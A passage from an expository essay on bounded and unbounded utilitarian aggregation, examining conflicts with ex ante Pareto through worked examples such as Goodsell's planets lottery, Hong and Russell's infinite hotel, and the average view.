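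Choosing a different bounded function doesn't avoid the conflict. Kosonen's general argument starts with a person who is indifferent between keeping what she has and an even chance of gaining or losing a fixed amount d.

1. Suppose the planner never objects to this gamble, whatever the total for everyone else.
2. Each further increase of d in the total must then raise social utility by at least as much as the previous one.
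3. After n increases, social utility has risen by at least n times the first rise. For large enough n, this exceeds any bound.
4. A planner with an upper bound must therefore object to the gamble at some total, although the person taking it doesn't mind and it affects nobody else.

We could try to make people's preferences match the planner's by making people cautious too. Suppose Ana's utility from a welfare level w is w/(w + 1), and social utility is the same function of total welfare. If Ana is the only person, she and the planner always agree. Now suppose a coin toss also determines other people's total welfare, which is 99 on heads and 0 on tails whatever Ana does.

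| Ana's option | Her welfare on heads | Her welfare on tails | Her expected utility | Expected social utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.745 |
| Risky | 5 | 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.662 |

Ana prefers the risky option. The planner prefers the safe one, because Ana's gain on heads comes when social utility is already close to its limit, while her loss on tails comes when she is the only one with any welfare. To keep agreeing with the planner, Ana would have to change her attitude to risk whenever other people's fortunes changed.

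Kosonen also considers applying the bounded function to the expected total instead of to the total in each outcome. This gives the right answer for Ana and Ben, since the lottery's expected total is 1 and the sure option's is 0.9. But this method ranks lotteries exactly as the expected total does whenever that total is finite, so the mugger's promises work as well as before. The population lottery also gets the highest possible score, and so does any chance of it, however small. The planner would give up any finite population for that chance, which violates continuity.

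### How close a bounded function comes to a weighted sum

A planner might tolerate small violations of ex ante Pareto. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, limits their size with a number ε. Whenever everyone finds lottery x at least as good as lottery y, the planner's utility for x may be at most ε below her utility for y. Nascimento proves that this condition holds exactly when there are nonnegative weights and a constant such that her utility for every lottery is within ε/2 of the weighted sum of individual utilities plus the constant. Harsanyi's result is the case where ε is 0.

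Suppose the planner's utility differs from the weighted sum by at most ε/2 for each lottery. If everyone finds x at least as good as y, the sum does not rank x below y, so the planner's utility for x is at most ε below its utility for y. The converse is harder, and Nascimento proves it with a minimax theorem.

For Ana and Ben, the largest violation involves two options. The first gives both people 1 with a 36.6% chance and 0 otherwise, and the second gives each a sure 0.366. Both people are indifferent between the options, but the planner's utility is 0.244 for the first and 0.423 for the second, so ε is the difference, 0.179. The closest weighted sum, T/3 + 0.089, is always within 0.089 of T/(T + 1).

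These numbers have to be compared with the range of the planner's utilities. Once ε is as large as that range, the condition rules nothing out, because even a planner who is indifferent between everything is within ε/2. With T/(T + 1), this nearly happens as the population grows.

| Number of people | Range of social utility | Largest violation, ε | Distance from closest weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
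| 2 | 0.667 | 0.179 | 0.089 |
| 99 | 0.990 | 0.810 | 0.405 |
| 9,999 | 0.9999 | 0.980 | 0.490 |

With 99 people, the planner can choose between a gamble that gives everyone 1 with a 10% chance and 0 otherwise, and a sure option that gives everyone 1/11. All 99 people prefer the gamble, but the planner prefers the sure option because its utility is 0.9, while the gamble's expected utility is 0.099.

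A planner can make the violations small by moving the bound far away. If social utility is T/(T + 8 trillion) and there are 8 billion people, the largest violation is about 1/4,000 of the range, so for that population she is almost a utilitarian. But if there could be any number of people, the largest violation again approaches the whole range. Moving the bound away also makes her more willing to pay the mugger.

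Nascimento's result doesn't depend on how we scale each person's utilities, since we can adjust the weights to compensate. Like Harsanyi's, it therefore gives no reason to prefer the zero-one rule.

### Lotteries over who exists

Conflicts with Pareto principles have sources besides bounding the total. Goodsell (2020), in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, finds a conflict that arises even if every life is equally good and we don't add anything up.

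In a simplified version, we toss a coin until it first lands heads, on toss n, and then toss a second coin once. One plan creates 2ⁿ happy people on Jupiter if the second coin lands heads and 2ⁿ happy people on Saturn if it lands tails. The other creates 2ⁿ happy people on each planet if the second coin lands heads and nobody if it lands tails. Each possible person has the same chance of existing under both plans and would have an equally good life under either.

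| Number of people created | Chance under the first plan | Chance under the second plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The numbers differ only in that the first plan has a 1/2 chance of creating two people where the second has a 1/2 chance of creating nobody. By stochastic dominance, the first plan is better if creating two happy people is better than creating nobody, and the second is better if we would rather not create them. Either way, the plans are not equally good, although no possible person has any reason to care which we choose.

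Anteriority fails here. Under this principle, two lotteries are equally good if each possible person has the same chance of existing in both and, given that she exists, the same chance of each level of welfare. It is a weak principle related to ex ante Pareto, and it doesn't require us to say whether existing is better for someone than never existing. Goodsell concludes that we should give up Anteriority because stochastic dominance is more fundamental.

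A utilitarian can't avoid the argument by returning to an unbounded total, because it doesn't assume a bound. But she can restrict Anteriority to lotteries in which only finitely many people have a chance of existing. Goodsell reports that this restricted principle is consistent with the others used in the argument. If individual welfare is unbounded, the restricted principle still conflicts with adding up welfare, for the same reason that two of Seidenfeld and colleagues' tickets can be worth more together than two others with the same chances. Goodsell notes that limits on how good or bad a life can be would avoid this conflict, so bounding each person's utility helps when the number of possible people is finite.

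### Infinitely many people

If there are infinitely many people, their utilities may have no finite total. Utilities between 0 and 1 can have a finite total, as with 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but the total is infinite if everyone has 0.5, and also if everyone has 0.6. A bounded function of the total would give both worlds its highest value, even though everyone is better off in the second. If we measure utility from a neutral point, so that it can be negative, the result can also depend on the order of addition. Suppose infinitely many people are at 0.4 and infinitely many at −0.4. The running total keeps returning to 0 if we add one of each in turn, but it grows without limit if we add two people at 0.4 for every one at −0.4.

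We could number the people 1, 2, 3 and so on and compare two worlds person by person instead of adding across people, but then impartiality conflicts with Pareto.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … |
| Second world | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |

The second world is better for persons 2, 6, 10 and so on, and worse for nobody, so by Pareto it is better. But we can match each person at 1 in the first world with a person at 1 in the second (4 with 2, 8 with 4, 12 with 6, and so on). We can match the people at 0 in the same way, so that everyone in both worlds is matched. If it doesn't matter who has which utility, the two worlds are equally good.

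With finitely many people this can't happen, because an extra person at 1 changes the count. We can remove the contradiction by requiring only that swapping finitely many people makes no difference. Even then, as the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003, no real-valued function, bounded or unbounded, can represent a ranking that satisfies both this weaker impartiality and Pareto.

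Uncertainty adds another problem. *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* (Hong and Russell 2024) describes a hotel with infinitely many guests, each of whom will get one cake or none. The guests form a red team and a blue team, each divided into groups. Group n of each team has 2 to the power n² people, so the first group has 2, the second 16, and the third 512.

In the first game, one coin toss picks a team, and then we toss another coin until it lands heads. If the first heads is on toss n, everyone in group n of the chosen team gets a cake. In the second game, we don't pick a team, and if the first heads is on toss n + 1, everyone in group n of both teams gets a cake. In either game, a guest in group n has a 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ chance of getting a cake, so by ex ante Pareto the games are equally good.

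| First heads | Cakes in the first game | Cakes in the second game |
|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Toss 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Toss 3 | 512 | 32 |
| Toss 4 | 65,536 | 1,024 |

Guests get more cakes in the first game whatever happens, so it is better by statewise dominance. This conflict doesn't require anyone's utility to be unbounded, since each guest has only two possible results. The hotel's guests also exist whatever we do, so the conflict doesn't come from comparing existence with non-existence.

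Hong and Russell show that it is enough to assume that we can make up for one group's losses by improving the lives of some other group, and to make a similarly weak assumption about risk. We don't need to assume that cakes are equally good for everyone, or that benefits add up. Many egalitarians accept the assumption about losses, and many people who ignore tiny probabilities accept the one about risk.

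### Whether utilitarianism undermines its own support

Michael St. Jules, among others, argues that these conflicts make the case for utilitarianism self-undermining. Harsanyi's argument assumes the independence axiom, which its defenders often support with money pumps. But a very similar money pump, like the one that costs Lin $50, works against anyone who ranks lotteries by an unbounded total. A utilitarian can avoid it by bounding the total, but she then has to give up ex ante Pareto, which Harsanyi's argument also assumes. Results like Goodsell's suggest that she can't keep even a weak version of ex ante Pareto in full generality.

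She could reply that the principles apply only to lotteries with finitely many outcomes. St. Jules rejects this reply, as Russell and Isaacs do, and adds that we can't be certain of any particular limit on how much value there could be. A better reply, which St. Jules considers defensible, is that rival views have the same problem. Goodsell's planets example raises it for anyone who wants to benefit people impartially, and Hong and Russell's result applies to many views besides utilitarianism.

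The argument doesn't affect Harsanyi's theorem for a fixed, finite group of people with bounded utilities. In that case, all of his conditions are consistent, and a weighted sum satisfies them. But a utilitarian wants to use the same sum for populations of every possible size, and the argument that supports it for small groups doesn't extend to all of those populations.

### What a utilitarian could give up

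She could accept an unbounded social utility. The total then satisfies ex ante Pareto in cases like Ana and Ben's. Goodsell defends unbounded utilities in general, and Wilkinson defends the willingness to gamble on tiny chances that comes with them. Kosonen points out that Harsanyi's original argument assumes continuity and so can't support an unbounded social utility, but mentions a version by the economist Marc Fleurbaey that relies on statewise dominance and impartiality instead. This utilitarian still has the problem of the planets and the usual problems with St. Petersburg lotteries.

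Some prioritarians reject ex ante Pareto for a separate reason: they give extra weight to people who end up badly off. That reason doesn't justify T/(T + 1), which ignores how a total is divided and makes the planner averse only to a low total. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that the principle is not well defined unless we restrict how we pick people out. Suppose either Ana or Ben holds a winning ticket, with equal chances, and a policy takes 1 from the winner and gives 2 to the loser. If we pick them out by name, each has an even chance of losing 1 or gaining 2, so the policy is better for both. If we pick them out as "the winner" and "the loser", the winner is certain to lose 1. We can't dismiss the example of the sure 0.45 this way, because in that example Ana and Ben always get the same amount as each other.

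Kosonen argues that people who avoid the mugger by ignoring tiny probabilities also have to give up ex ante Pareto. If ten million people each accept a one-in-two-million risk of death for a candy bar, and each ignores risks below one in a million, the deal is better for everyone. But it will probably kill about five people, and a planner can't ignore that. Ex ante Pareto therefore gives us no reason to prefer ignoring small probabilities to bounding the total.

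Another option, which Harsanyi favoured, is to replace the total with the average. The average of utilities between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1, however many people there are, and for a fixed, finite population it satisfies ex ante Pareto. But when the population can change, the average can rank creating one person with a bad life above creating ten people with good ones. Suppose ten people are each 0.4 above neutral. Adding one person at 0.1 below neutral lowers the average to about 0.35 above neutral, while adding ten people at 0.1 above neutral lowers it to 0.25. Goodsell's planets are also a problem for the average if there are already people whose lives are better or worse than the new ones.

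Finally, she could limit the population she considers. If there can be at most N people, the total is at most N, and she can keep both the sum and ex ante Pareto. She might count only people who already exist, but this leaves out future generations, whose preferences most utilitarians want to include. She might instead rely on a physical limit to how many people the universe can hold, but she would have to be certain of it, because even a tiny chance of a population with no upper limit can make the expected total infinite. Kosonen adds that the physical limit might be so high that the mugger could still offer enough orphans to make her pay.
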